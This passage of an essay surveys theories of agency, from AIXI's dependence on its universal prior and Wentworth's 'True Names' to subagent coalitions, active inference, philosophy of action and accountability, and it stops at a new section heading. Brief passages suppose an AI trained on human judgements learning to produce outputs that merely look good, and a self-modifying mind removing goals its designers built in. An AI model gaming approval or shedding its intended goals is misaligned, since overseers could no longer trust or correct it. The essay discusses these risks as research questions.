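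Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart from other policies either. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. This is Wald's admissibility, with environments as the states. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the result but warns that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving, because other agents start with far more knowledge about Earth. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense. For any policy and any rival that might dominate it, they find a point where the two would act differently, and some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's. For the walker, dominance ruled out doing the opposite of the forecast because neither kind of weather rewarded it, but here it rules out no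 policy, because every policy is rewarded in some computable environment.

If only finitely many steps matter to the agent, then for any policy, even doing nothing, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one. Defining an agent as something that "acts like AIXI with some universal prior" therefore excludes almost nothing. Economists have the same problem if they allow a shopper to be indifferent between all baskets, since indifference would explain any purchase. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

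This doesn't refute the description of an agent that AIXI shares with Savage. Savage never claimed that his axioms would pick out the right prior, and AIXI still specifies what to do once someone has chosen one. But AIXI's behavior depends on that choice, which Hutter's definition had seemed to make unnecessary. Solomonoff's predictor comes close to making it unnecessary, because the choice of prior makes so little difference to the predictor's mistakes.

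### Replies

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the bad machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that AIXI could use instead. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. One could instead require that AIXI's machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

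Another answer is to make the agent explore. *Bad Universal Priors* describes Tor Lattimore's modified agent, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the machine. But the best possible is measured from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap where every action is equally bad. It may also have to try actions that it expects to be disastrous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends exploration, for instance by Thompson sampling. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred would give an environment without the threat. Exploration can therefore free AIXI from a bad prior, but the agent then no longer simply maximises expected utility.

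The computable versions of AIXI have a similar weakness. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a version with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, so the agent no longer has to receive rewards. They show that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can collect a payoff of 1 − 1/t once, at any step t it chooses, waiting one more step is always better.

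Wyeth and Hutter also question the usual interpretation of AIXI's beliefs. Some of the programs in its prior stop making predictions after a while, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to what happens next add up to less than one. Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is as natural to treat it as complete ignorance of what happens next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for every way of sharing out the missing probability, and it can judge each policy by the worst case in the set.

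The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but half the remaining probability goes missing each time the agent takes the risk. The first reward counts for half, the next for a quarter, and so on. If missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3 and always playing safe is worth 1, so the agent should play safe. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst, which here is a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is zero.

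Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They also keep the weights 2^(−K(ν)), so the choice of machine matters as much as before. But they show that AIXI's core doesn't depend on rewards or even on a single prior. In the same year, Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy used such sets of probabilities in their work on regret.

### The fields side by side

The table shows what each field uses for the four parts of the proposed core. Garrido-Merchán graded only the links between game theory and reinforcement learning. The other grades come from applying his test more loosely.

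| Field | Options | Beliefs | Preferences | Choice rule | Strength of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Acts | One probability function, derived from the ranking of acts | Utilities, derived from the same ranking | Maximise expected utility | Identity with statistics, since a decision rule is an act |
| Statistics | Decision rules | A prior, often one of many that fit | Losses, taken as given | Avoid dominated rules | Reduction to expected utility in finite problems, by the complete class theorem |
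| Economics | Affordable baskets | None in the basic theory | Utilities, inferred from purchases | Buy the best affordable basket | Identity with decision theory if the goods are bets, otherwise only preferences in common |
| Game theory | Strategies | Probabilities for the other players' choices | Payoffs | Best response, with equilibrium as a condition on all players | Identity with decision theory for one player, often only analogy for several learners |
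| Online learning | Options in each round | Weights, which are probabilities only for certain losses | Losses, taken as given | Favour options with low past losses | Identity with Bayes' rule in one case, theorems linking low regret to equilibrium |
| Reinforcement learning | Policies | Known or estimated probabilities, or only scores for actions | Rewards, often set by a designer | Maximise expected total reward | Identity with one-player games, reduction from utility theory if the fifth axiom holds |
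| Algorithmic probability | Policies | A universal prior | Rewards, or utilities over histories | Maximise expected utility | Identity with decision theory, once someone has chosen the machine |

The fields differ most in how they treat beliefs, although Wyeth named probability theory as an example of what they share. The shopper in Afriat's theorem doesn't need probabilities because she knows what she is buying. The users of Hedge and Q-learning do face uncertainty, but they keep a running score for each option instead of assigning probabilities to outcomes. All seven fields therefore share a smaller core than the one Savage described: options, something to rank them by, and a rule for choosing. When the outcome is uncertain, an agent also needs a way to account for that uncertainty, but only some of the theories require probabilities.

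## The view that the right concepts are missing

Options, a ranking and a rule for choosing are a weak basis for a theory of agency, because they also fit a walker who only obeys a card by the door and the average of a crowd of random shoppers. Wyeth's critics draw different conclusions from gaps like these. Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen think researchers lack the concepts to describe what goes on inside an agent. Ngo thinks researchers have a working theory, expected utility maximisation, and should look for a better one.

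One commenter on *We are confused about agency* thought the practical science of minds lags far behind the physics of solids and liquids, but disliked the slogan because it suggests that maximising expected utility is wrong even for an ideal agent. The commenter wanted to keep these two claims separate.

### How a bacterium finds sugar

Wentworth gives the example of the bacterium E. coli in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. If someone drops a sugar cube into a dish of water, the concentration of sugar falls with distance from the cube. Because a bacterium is so small, its measurements of the concentration are very noisy, and it has to follow the trend over time. It swims in one direction and keeps going if the concentration is rising. If the concentration is falling, it stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random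 direction.

This works without any steering. Suppose half of the tumbles point the bacterium towards the sugar and half point it away, but runs towards the sugar last two seconds on average and runs away from it last one. For every three seconds of swimming, the bacterium then gets closer, on average, by the distance it swims in one second.

To do this, the cell needs some record of the recent past. In Wentworth's simplified account, it attaches phosphate groups to a molecule on its surface when it senses sugar and removes them at a steady rate. Another process returns their number to a baseline if the sugar concentration stays high. The number is therefore high while the concentration is rising and low while it is falling.

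A small dynamical system, meaning a set of equations for how quantities change, can do the same job. Let s be the concentration of sugar and m a chemical level that drifts towards it:

rate of change of m = (s − m) / τ

The constant τ sets how slowly m catches up with s. If τ is 3 seconds, m settles 3 units below s when the sugar rises by one unit a second, and 3 units above s when the sugar falls at the same rate. A cell that tumbles less often when s − m is positive will move towards the sugar.

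Biologists describe E. coli as collecting information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions, but their equations contain only chemical levels and rates. Wentworth complains that nobody knows how to get from the equations to the description. A procedure for doing this would take the equations of a physical system, without labels for what the variables mean, and identify which parts form a model of the world, what that model is about, and what the system is trying to achieve.

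This is hard even for the little system above, because its equations fit several readings. It seems natural to call m a memory of recent sugar and sugar the goal. The goal could also be an active sensor, since another chemical that triggered the same sensor would attract the cell just as well. Or it could be a large value of s − m, or infrequent tumbling. A biologist prefers sugar because she knows that it feeds bacteria. A real E. coli has about 4,400 genes, so nobody could sort through its full equations by eye.

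Wentworth wants to know what a bacterium's wanting sugar consists of. Savage's theorem doesn't supply the translation. Even with a complete ranking of acts, which no bacterium provides, the theorem could show only that the cell behaves as if it wanted sugar.

He thinks there must be an answer, because biologists get real understanding from treating cells as agents, and something must explain that intuition. He argues that if people can understand something intuitively, they can understand it mathematically. This doesn't quite follow, because people also find it helpful to say that water seeks its own level, and physicists haven't needed a concept of seeking to explain what water does. But the same intuition helps with bacteria, markets and neural networks, which is some evidence that these systems have something in common.

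### Definitions that survive pressure

In his 2022 post *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth begins his account of how to recognise the right concept with engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. They could check that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signal inside, but a leak can pass this test and still reveal information. Suppose the inside signal is −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, because −1 and 1 produce the same leak. An eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the inside signal exactly, and one who picks up a 1 can rule out 0.

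Mutual information measures everything that one signal reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = sum over x and y of P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits in the inside signal. If the engineers reduce it to zero, the two signals are independent, and nobody can learn anything about the inside signal from the leak.

Wentworth calls a definition like this the "True Name" of a concept, because it keeps working when someone optimises hard against it. Correlation is only a proxy, and under Goodhart's law proxies fail once people make them targets. In one story, a Soviet factory produced tiny useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and great lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. Wentworth worries that an AI system trained on people's judgements of what is good will learn to produce things that merely look good to them.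 He wants True Names for human values (or some substitute), optimisation, goals, world models and abstraction.

Even a calculation of mutual information covers only the channel that the engineers considered. If the device's power consumption also varies with its secrets, they can leak even when the radio calculation is correct. Wentworth grants that people can succeed without a True Name. One-time pads, which encrypt a message with a random key used only once, were obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But he argues that people without the right definition can't tell which parts of a method matter, and they got encryption wrong many times.

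Wentworth proposes that a True Name should turn up in many places, and that it should be possible to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect. Expected utility does well on the first test, since it recurs across most of the fields compared earlier, but badly on the second. Becker's random shoppers fit a utility function on average without maximising anything. Similarly, a policy that reads its actions from a table can score well on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence without having the other properties people expect of intelligence. By Wentworth's standard, the existing literature has at most some of the right concepts.

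Weak theorems can also be a sign of a poor concept. Wentworth thinks research on modularity has this problem. Modularity is the tendency of evolved organisms and trained networks to divide into parts whose components interact mostly with each other. Researchers measure it with rough formulas from graph theory, and he expects theorems about those formulas to have strong assumptions and weak conclusions.

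### Why the concepts might have to come together

Wyeth advised naming confusions one at a time. Wentworth has a reason to doubt that this will work. In the 1660s Isaac Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration more or less at once, because thinking about force alone could not have confirmed that he had the right idea of it. The confirmation came from a simple relation among all three, F = ma. Wentworth told Filan that he expects intelligence, agency, optimisation and world models to be worked out together in the same way.

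The bacterium partly supports his view. Whether m is a memory of sugar or just a trigger for tumbling depends on the cell's goal, and the evidence for the goal depends on how we interpret m, so anyone who tried to define "world model" before "goal" would get stuck. But Newton could check his equation against falling bodies and planets, and it is much less clear what measurement could confirm an equation relating goals to world models.

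### What determines a mind's effects?

Benson-Tilsen asked Wyeth which concepts he thought were necessary, and pointed to the question of what determines a mind's effects on the world, which he believes existing work hardly addresses. A list of every neuron or transistor and everything in the mind's surroundings would be a true answer, but it wouldn't help someone build a mind with particular effects. Similarly, if you ask a woman why she moved her hand, you want to know what she was trying to do, and you can't learn that from a list of the neurons that fired.

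A designer could instead run the mind, watch what it does and adjust it until the results are right. This works only if she can check every case. Programmers can't do that even for a routine that sorts lists, because just twenty different numbers can be arranged in more than two billion billion orders.

Benson-Tilsen is looking for an element of a mind that is small enough for a person to work with but still determines what the mind ultimately does. The element also has to last, since a mind that can modify itself may eventually remove a goal that its designers built in. He accepts that some minds may contain no such element.

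A utility function, the obvious candidate, ranks outcomes under some description, which a mind can come to reject. Suppose a medieval doctor wants to balance her patients' humours and then learns that there are no humours. She has to decide what she cared about all along, perhaps their health or their comfort, and expected utility theory applies only once she has decided.

Wyeth doubted that the question has a clean answer in general, and asked what determines the course of an embryo or an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen replied that these are poor comparisons, because an embryo is easy to disrupt and won't return to its course, whereas a mind can direct itself. He underrates embryos, since one that splits in its first days can become healthy twins. But the doctor's case is hard because a mind can reconsider what it is becoming, which an embryo can't do.

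The two men have little evidence beyond their own reading on whether the literature already contains the answer. Benson-Tilsen looked through several fields and mostly didn't find it, while Wyeth found that existing work modelled agency better than he had expected. Benson-Tilsen adds that a large literature is weak evidence of adequate concepts. After Linnaeus, biologists had a scheme for classifying every species and might have thought they were no longer confused, though Darwin and genetics were still to come. This warning is fair, but it applies to any science at any time, so it can't show that the study of agency in particular lacks the right concepts.

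### Whether the gap is in agency or in alignment

Wyeth agrees that researchers lack the concepts needed for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He told Benson-Tilsen that "we are confused about AI alignment" is a narrower and more useful claim.

One of his examples is communication. It is easier to design a powerful learning algorithm than one whose knowledge people can read, and he is unsure what "readable" would mean. Approximations to AIXI tend to become opaque as they run, although the theory behind them is clear. He groups communication, which concerns people's trust in a system, with corrigibility, which concerns the system's trust in people, and calls the shared problem "understanding trust", a phrase he associates with Abram Demski. He also thinks designers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing what to build. Programmers can write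 a program they can prove correct, even though no method can verify every program.

Benson-Tilsen granted the point about programs and that designers may not need to understand all minds. But he thought the narrower slogan gives the false impression that researchers understand agents and their goals as long as nobody tries to change the goals. He argued that because a mind may alter itself, one has to understand minds quite well to know which of their features will last, and a trustworthy feature that doesn't last is of little use. He estimated, using figures he admitted to inventing, that about half of alignment falls within the core theory of minds. Wyeth still thought it was a strategic mistake to study what a mind is when the goal is to understand what trust is.

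Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than this suggests. Wyeth claims that one person could assemble a picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or a little worse. Benson-Tilsen called that a low bar and wondered whether they disagreed at all. Their remaining disagreement is only partly about how to classify the missing concepts. We lack a way to translate the equations describing a bacterium into its goals, even though nobody is trying to align bacteria. So at least one of the gaps is in the theory of agency itself, and Wyeth's narrower slogan leaves it out.

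### Anomalies in a working theory

Ngo's argument rests on anomalies, meaning cases that expected utility theory handles badly. His comment didn't list any, but there are several candidates. The delivery company with a fuel limit had a reasonable goal that no utility function captures. AIXI can behave absurdly with the wrong universal machine. Wentworth's example is a financial market, which can be impossible to exploit even though it has no utility function. Ngo advises studying the clearest anomalies as clues, whether or not they matter for a practical problem.

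Ngo compared the situation with physics before Einstein. Someone could have told a physicist who was confused about space and time that many successful equations already used both, or that he should concentrate on what affected his practical work. Ngo thinks both replies would have been mistaken. Wyeth answered that Einstein began with a specific problem, which was that light has the same speed for observers moving at different speeds. He added that one elegant theory seldom replaces another outside physics, and that AI safety is more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity. Another commenter thought that, on that comparison, the field had got about as far as the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published 66 years before the landing.

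Einstein's starting point is as good an example of Ngo's method as of Wyeth's, since it was both a specific confusion and an anomaly. Wyeth is right, though, that an anomaly doesn't guarantee a better theory. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, and the explanation was another planet, Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers looked for another planet, but this time the laws were wrong. Nobody could tell the two cases apart beforehand. The walker's taste for variety looked like an anomaly, but as with Uranus, the existing theory could explain it once the theorist included the previous walk in the state. The fuel limit might be like Mercury's orbit and require a new theory. Ngo acknowledged that his argument assumes that a clean theory of bounded agents exists, which Wyeth doubts.

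### Agents made of smaller agents

Ngo's candidate for the better theory defines an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents, instead of as something with beliefs and a goal. He proposed it at a 2025 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. He argued that an agent needs subagents to be robust in hard domains, especially where it has to invent new concepts, and concluded that AIXI, which has no subagents, is irrelevant to understanding agency. His definition implies that every agent contains further agents without end, unless the lowest-level subagents count as agents for some other reason.

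Wyeth asked what the coalition is for, if not to approximate an expected utility maximiser. He finds the idea plausible if the coalition is only a good way to build such a maximiser, but then the idea describes how agents work internally and doesn't change the old account of what they do.

A coalition can, however, behave unlike any maximiser of expected utility. Suppose two friends have one concert ticket. As a pair they don't mind which of them goes, but they would rather toss a coin than hand the ticket to either. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case to argue against adding up people's utilities. A defender of the standard theory can treat "got the ticket in a fair toss" as a different outcome from "got the ticket", and a utility function then fits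 again. But the outcome now includes how the friends decided, which a theory of coalitions is meant to explain.

Ngo also believes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning they hold both for small agents and for the larger agents that those form. He infers that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI. If he is right, he has as much reason as Wyeth to want someone to read across the existing fields.

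His proposal draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, told Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that its supporters claim roughly a general theory of agency in living systems. Its central move is to treat goals as a kind of prediction. An agent has expectations about what it will observe, and it can reduce its surprise either by revising them or by acting to make them true. The surprise of an observation is

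surprise = −log₂ P(observation)

Suppose the walker expects, with probability 0.95, to arrive dry. Arriving dry has a surprise of about 0.07 bits, and arriving wet about 4.32 bits. If the chance of rain is 40%, the expected surprise is about 1.77 bits without an umbrella and 0.07 with one, so she carries it. This part of the theory is the same as maximizing expected utility, with the logarithm of the probability as the utility. The full theory also gives the agent a reason to gather information. It has to keep her expectation of being dry separate from her forecast of the weather, because otherwise she could avoid surprise by ignoring the clouds.

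Kulveit likes that goals and beliefs become the same type of thing, so they can pass between levels. A company's expectation that a product will ship on Friday is a goal for the department that makes the product. If the department reports a delay, the company can revise its expectation or press the department harder.

In his 2024 post *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit asks for a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents. He wants the same type of object at every level, so a model in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The objects must represent something like beliefs and goals, and the theory must be able to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the parts lose agency as the whole gains it. He would also like the theory to define what it means for the whole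 to be kind to its parts.

Kulveit compares the present with the time before game theory, when people had scattered knowledge of conflict from warfare, gambling and board games, and few suspected that the same mathematics applied to all of them. Game theory does not fill the gap he describes, since it can treat a team as one agent only when a planner directs it. He admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what makes a group a real agent.

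A reviewer of the post sketched an example in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. A player or group has intent if some beliefs and some utility function make its choice the single best one. If both players choose heads, the pair has intent, because it might value two heads above every other outcome. If both toss, the pair has no intent, because its expected utility is an average over the four outcomes and can't exceed the utility of the best one. Each player alone still has intent when she tosses, because she might want the coins to match and believe that the other player will foil any definite choice, so that tossing is her only chance of a match.

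By this definition, the friends who prefer to toss a coin for their ticket are not a single agent, even though they cooperate like the members of Ngo's coalitions. The reviewer thinks a full theory of groups requires a theory of single agents first. Ngo would instead explain the single agent by the cooperation of its parts.

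## The view that agency is a family of related things

Ngo and Kulveit hope to find one kind of object at every level, from the parts of a mind to a company, but Wyeth doubts that anyone will. In *We are confused about agency* he compares confusion about agency with confusion about life. Biologists know general principles, such as evolution by natural selection, features that most organisms share, such as carrying genetic information in DNA, and limits that thermodynamics sets for all organisms. Yet organisms work through many separate mechanisms, some more confusing than others. Wyeth thinks agents likewise take many forms, tend to solve common problems in similar ways, and face the same hard limits.

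Learning theory already has one such limit, since no algorithm can guarantee less regret than Hedge against the worst possible data. A bacterium's tumbling and Q-learning's table of scores are very different mechanisms, but both solve the problem of improving one's position without a model of the environment.

### What the history of biology can show

Benson-Tilsen accepted that life was perhaps the best available comparison, but used it to argue against Wyeth. Besides pointing to the large literature biologists had before Darwin, he noted that even a biologist in 1900, who had Darwin's theory, knew nothing of gene regulatory networks, in which the products of some genes switch others on and off. These networks explain how a nerve cell and a liver cell can carry the same DNA but behave so differently. He guessed that biologists in 2026 lack other concepts this important, though he couldn't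 say for certain which. Wyeth suggested that agency might be intricate rather than confusing, and Benson-Tilsen answered that it was both.

Wyeth replied that biologists before Darwin lacked even a partial answer to central questions such as where species come from. He suspects that the theory of agency is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, but says he doesn't know enough history to be sure. But he also wondered whether he would have mistaken Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's false but partly promising explanation of how species adapt for a well-developed theory. He thought people could have made this mistake only for a short time, because Lamarck and Darwin were contemporaries. However, Lamarck published his main account in 1809, the year Darwin was born, and *On the Origin of Species* came out fifty years later, which is long enough for a biologist's whole career.

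The biologist of 1900 is a harder case for Wyeth, because she had a true unifying theory and still lacked a basic concept. But she had a clue that something was missing. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a dividing sea urchin egg, and each grew into a complete larva. He could find no mechanical explanation and eventually decided that something non-physical must guide development. The theory of agency has a similar puzzle in the bacterium, because nobody can translate its equations into goals. This is some evidence for Benson-Tilsen's view.

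The analogy with life supports studying agency without a sharp definition, since disagreement about whether viruses are alive hasn't held up research on them. But it doesn't show whether the theory of agency is as developed as biology was in 1800, in 1900 or in 2026. A variety of mechanisms doesn't rule out a deep general theory either. Benson-Tilsen points out that a laptop's operating system needs separate code for the keyboard, the screen and the wifi, but its design still follows principles that people can understand.

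The comparison with DNA is weaker. Organisms share DNA because they descend from common ancestors, but a bacterium, a company and a chess program have no common ancestor that was an agent. If they have something in common, they probably have it because they face similar problems, just as birds and bats both have wings because they fly.

### Wyeth's verdicts

Wyeth calls agents an "empirical cluster" of things that share properties such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets. But he agreed, "for fun", to classify a commenter's long list of examples. The table gives nine of his answers. The last two columns show roughly whether each example has the shared core (options, something to rank them by, and a rule for choosing) and the narrow target he mentions.

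| Case | Wyeth's verdict | Fits the shared core? | Steers towards a narrow target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A very weak agent, or none | Yes | Yes |
| Rocket steered with a Kalman filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Membrane of *E. coli* | Agent frame unlikely to be useful | Loosely | No |
| Nematode worm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ant swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, the company | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
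| Evolution by natural selection | No | Loosely | No |
| AIXI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solomonoff inductor | Sort of | Yes | No |

The shared core doesn't predict Wyeth's verdicts well. It fits everything on the list, so someone using it would answer yes every time and miss all his doubts. A thermostat has two options and ranks them by how close they bring the room to a set temperature. Evolution has rival variants, which differ in reproductive success, and a process that favours the more successful ones. Even a membrane fits if we treat whatever its channels do as what it prefers.

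His own cluster does better. A membrane has several loosely connected functions, and evolution isn't heading toward any particular outcome. The thermostat, which steers without learning or planning, and the Solomonoff inductor, which learns without steering, both count as doubtful cases.

The rocket falls between a thermostat and a clear case of an agent. Its computer uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to the more reliable one. If the computer predicts an altitude of 1,000 metres, the radar reads 1,030, and the radar's error has twice the variance of the prediction's, the new estimate is 1,010. This is Bayes' rule for normally distributed errors, so the rocket has something like beliefs, which a simple thermostat lacks. But the rocket doesn't get better at flying, so it learns only if keeping track of its own position counts as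 learning.

This is weak support for the cluster, because the same person chose both the features and the verdicts. In some cases Wyeth also judged whether it was useful to describe something as an agent, rather than whether it was one. He said the agent frame was sometimes useful for the United Kingdom and almost never useful for all of humanity over the last thousand years. But something might be an agent even if describing it as one isn't useful.

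### Acting for a reason

Philosophers usually start from intentional action, which Wyeth's cluster leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception, from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that an agent is a being that can act intentionally. If you turn on a light and this alerts a burglar, alerting him is something you did, because you turned on the light on purpose. Acting on purpose is closely tied to acting for a reason, and a reason typically combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. The walker takes her umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will keep her dry.

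So far this conception is close to the mathematical chooser, with a utility for the goal and a probability for the belief. But the standard theory built on it also requires the goal and belief to cause the action in the right way. In an example of Davidson's, a climber intends to loosen his hold on a rope to be rid of the man hanging from it, but the intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by itself. A theorist who knew his utilities and beliefs would have correctly predicted that he would let go, but he hasn't acted. Savage's axioms place no condition on what causes a choice, so they can't be used to distinguish this case from murder.

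Many philosophers also think that intentions are more than beliefs and desires, a view associated especially with Michael Bratman's work on planning. Someone who decides on Monday to go walking on Friday usually stops weighing the question and arranges her week around the walk. A policy can specify what she does on Friday, but it doesn't represent her having already decided. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons care about which desires move them to act, as a smoker does when he wishes he didn't want cigarettes.

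Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the attitudes these conditions require, so a dog would not qualify. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a less demanding kind, "minimal agency". A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that regulates its interactions with that environment to continue existing. Bacteria qualify, but existing artificial systems don't, because they have no metabolism. Wyeth counts the dog, the rocket and a robot arm as agents. Davidson's standard would exclude all three, and Barandiaran's would admit only the dog.

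The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the standard theory may describe one central kind of agency among several. This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain what makes them all kinds of agency.

### Whether actions have anything in common

Elijah Millgram, a philosopher at the University of Utah, thinks there may be no answer to the question of what agency is. In *Segmented Agency* (2013), he argues that most moral philosophers share a mistaken conception of agency. In *Bounded Agency* (2019), he writes that recent work has largely tried to characterise an ideal agent and has understood real agency as a defective version of it. Decision theorists often treat limited agents the same way.

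Millgram made his most radical proposal in 2010. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, quotes him as saying that "action" and "agent" are family-resemblance concepts, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for cluster concepts such as "game". Millgram finds exceptions even to bland claims about action, such as the claim that it makes progress towards an end point.

He also compares theories of action to styles of computer programming. Structured programming, which builds programs from well-defined parts, was an invention. He says it would be crazy for computer scientists to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. Similarly, in his view, philosophers should ask which ways of organising action people can devise and what each is good for.

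Walden replies that the exceptions may show only that nobody has found the right account yet. People invented games, so we can be fairly sure they don't have a hidden common nature, but we can't assume this about agency. He also finds a paradox in the stronger claim that agency must lack a fixed nature. Millgram argues that people can "reprogram" themselves for new ways of life, from drawing comics to teaching French poetry. But then that ability looks like part of the nature of human agency. Walden instead proposes that agency, like art, is "essentially contested". People keep inventing ways to live, others must recognise them as ways of living, and the argument about what counts never ends.

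Walden's proposal may suit human lives, but it is little help with a worm, which doesn't invent a way of life or need anyone to recognise it. Millgram's programming analogy also supports his opponents more than he suggests. There are many styles of programming, but the same theory of what programs can compute applies to every general-purpose language. Likewise, agents could organise their actions in many ways, and one theory could still describe what any of them can achieve.

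### One slime mould, four sciences

Scientists disagree about agency even when they study the same organism. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) describes a slime mould, a single cell that spreads through a maze, withdraws from dead ends and settles on the shortest path to food. If researchers cut that path, the mould soon finds the second-best one. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hallgren holds that to call the mould an agent is to choose a way of modelling it, and he imagines how four disciplines would choose.

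A control theorist would treat each tube of the mould as a feedback loop that corrects departures from a set level. With ρᵢ for the density of living material in tube i and ρᵢ* for its set level, the equation is

rate of change of ρᵢ = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β × sum over neighbouring tubes j of (ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent, since it has no memory system and no representation of a goal. A developmental biologist would see many small regions that can each sense and respond, and would expect the mould to adapt to disturbances it had never encountered. A computer scientist would analyse it as a parallel search and work out how the solution time grows with the size of the maze.

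Some of these disagreements are only about the word "agent". The control theorist calls the mould a minimal agent and the cognitive scientist doesn't, but in Hallgren's account both expect that experience in one maze won't help it in the next. The biologist and the control theorist agree that it has goals but disagree about how it will cope with something new.

Hallgren's sketches are also not ready to test. He says the control theorist's equation predicts convergence on the best path, but the equation contains no path lengths. Each density settles at a value that depends on the set levels and the connections between tubes, so these levels and connections would already have to encode the shortest path.

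Hallgren also tabulates which features six fields need in their models. All six need goals and limits on computation, while only cognitive science needs a theory of mind, the ability to model what others think. This overlap might reflect a common core or only shared labels. Hallgren calls the entries illustrative, and "goal" means reproductive success in evolutionary biology and a target level in control theory.

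### Agency as answerability

Timaite and Castelle go further and deny that agency is a property of the slime mould or of any individual. They argue that people attribute agency to one another, partly by deciding who has to answer for what happened. They therefore call it nonsensical to say that an AI model's agency is "increasing", and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They also warn that companies can use talk of autonomous agents to shift blame away from themselves.

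Timaite and Castelle compare definitions using a scheme by Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which has two dimensions. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, and having rights and duties to act. They examine six definitions from 1990s AI research. All six include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any kind of accountability.

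They are right that accountability depends on other people. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, which made the pigs accountable without changing what they could do. But their scheme also includes flexibility, which can increase. A rocket with a better filter has more control over where it goes, whether or not anyone blames it for a crash. Ahearn's remark therefore seems right about accountability but wrong about control.

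### A family or a shared word

*Agency is not a natural kind* suggests how people could keep using the word "agency" even if the concept has no core. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity is a convenient summary of other facts, and that questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about those facts. The post treats agency as a similar summary of facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. The summary works well when people apply it to each other, but it may mislead us about other systems, such as AI.

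A summary like this is useful only if the facts tend to go together. A shared name doesn't guarantee that they do, since "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but have different chemical compositions. If agency is a family with a real core, knowing that a system has some of the features should help predict the others, and something should explain why they go together. One could test whether they do by taking many systems, from thermostats to companies, and blocking each system's usual route to its target, offering it easily obtained information, and changing its surroundings so that it has to learn. If the systems that find another route also tend to use the information and learn, the features form a cluster.

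Results about one member of the family should also carry over to others. This sometimes happens between the mathematical fields. For example, a learning rule can be used to prove the minimax theorem, and the equation for a population of hawks and doves also describes a single learner. Like these choosers, the philosophers' agent has beliefs and goals, so some results should apply to it too, though none would show that the climber's hand slipped. Answerability has the weakest connection to the rest of the family, because a court can't use any theorem about regret or expected utility to decide whom to blame.

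## The view that agency lies in the description, and tests for detecting agents

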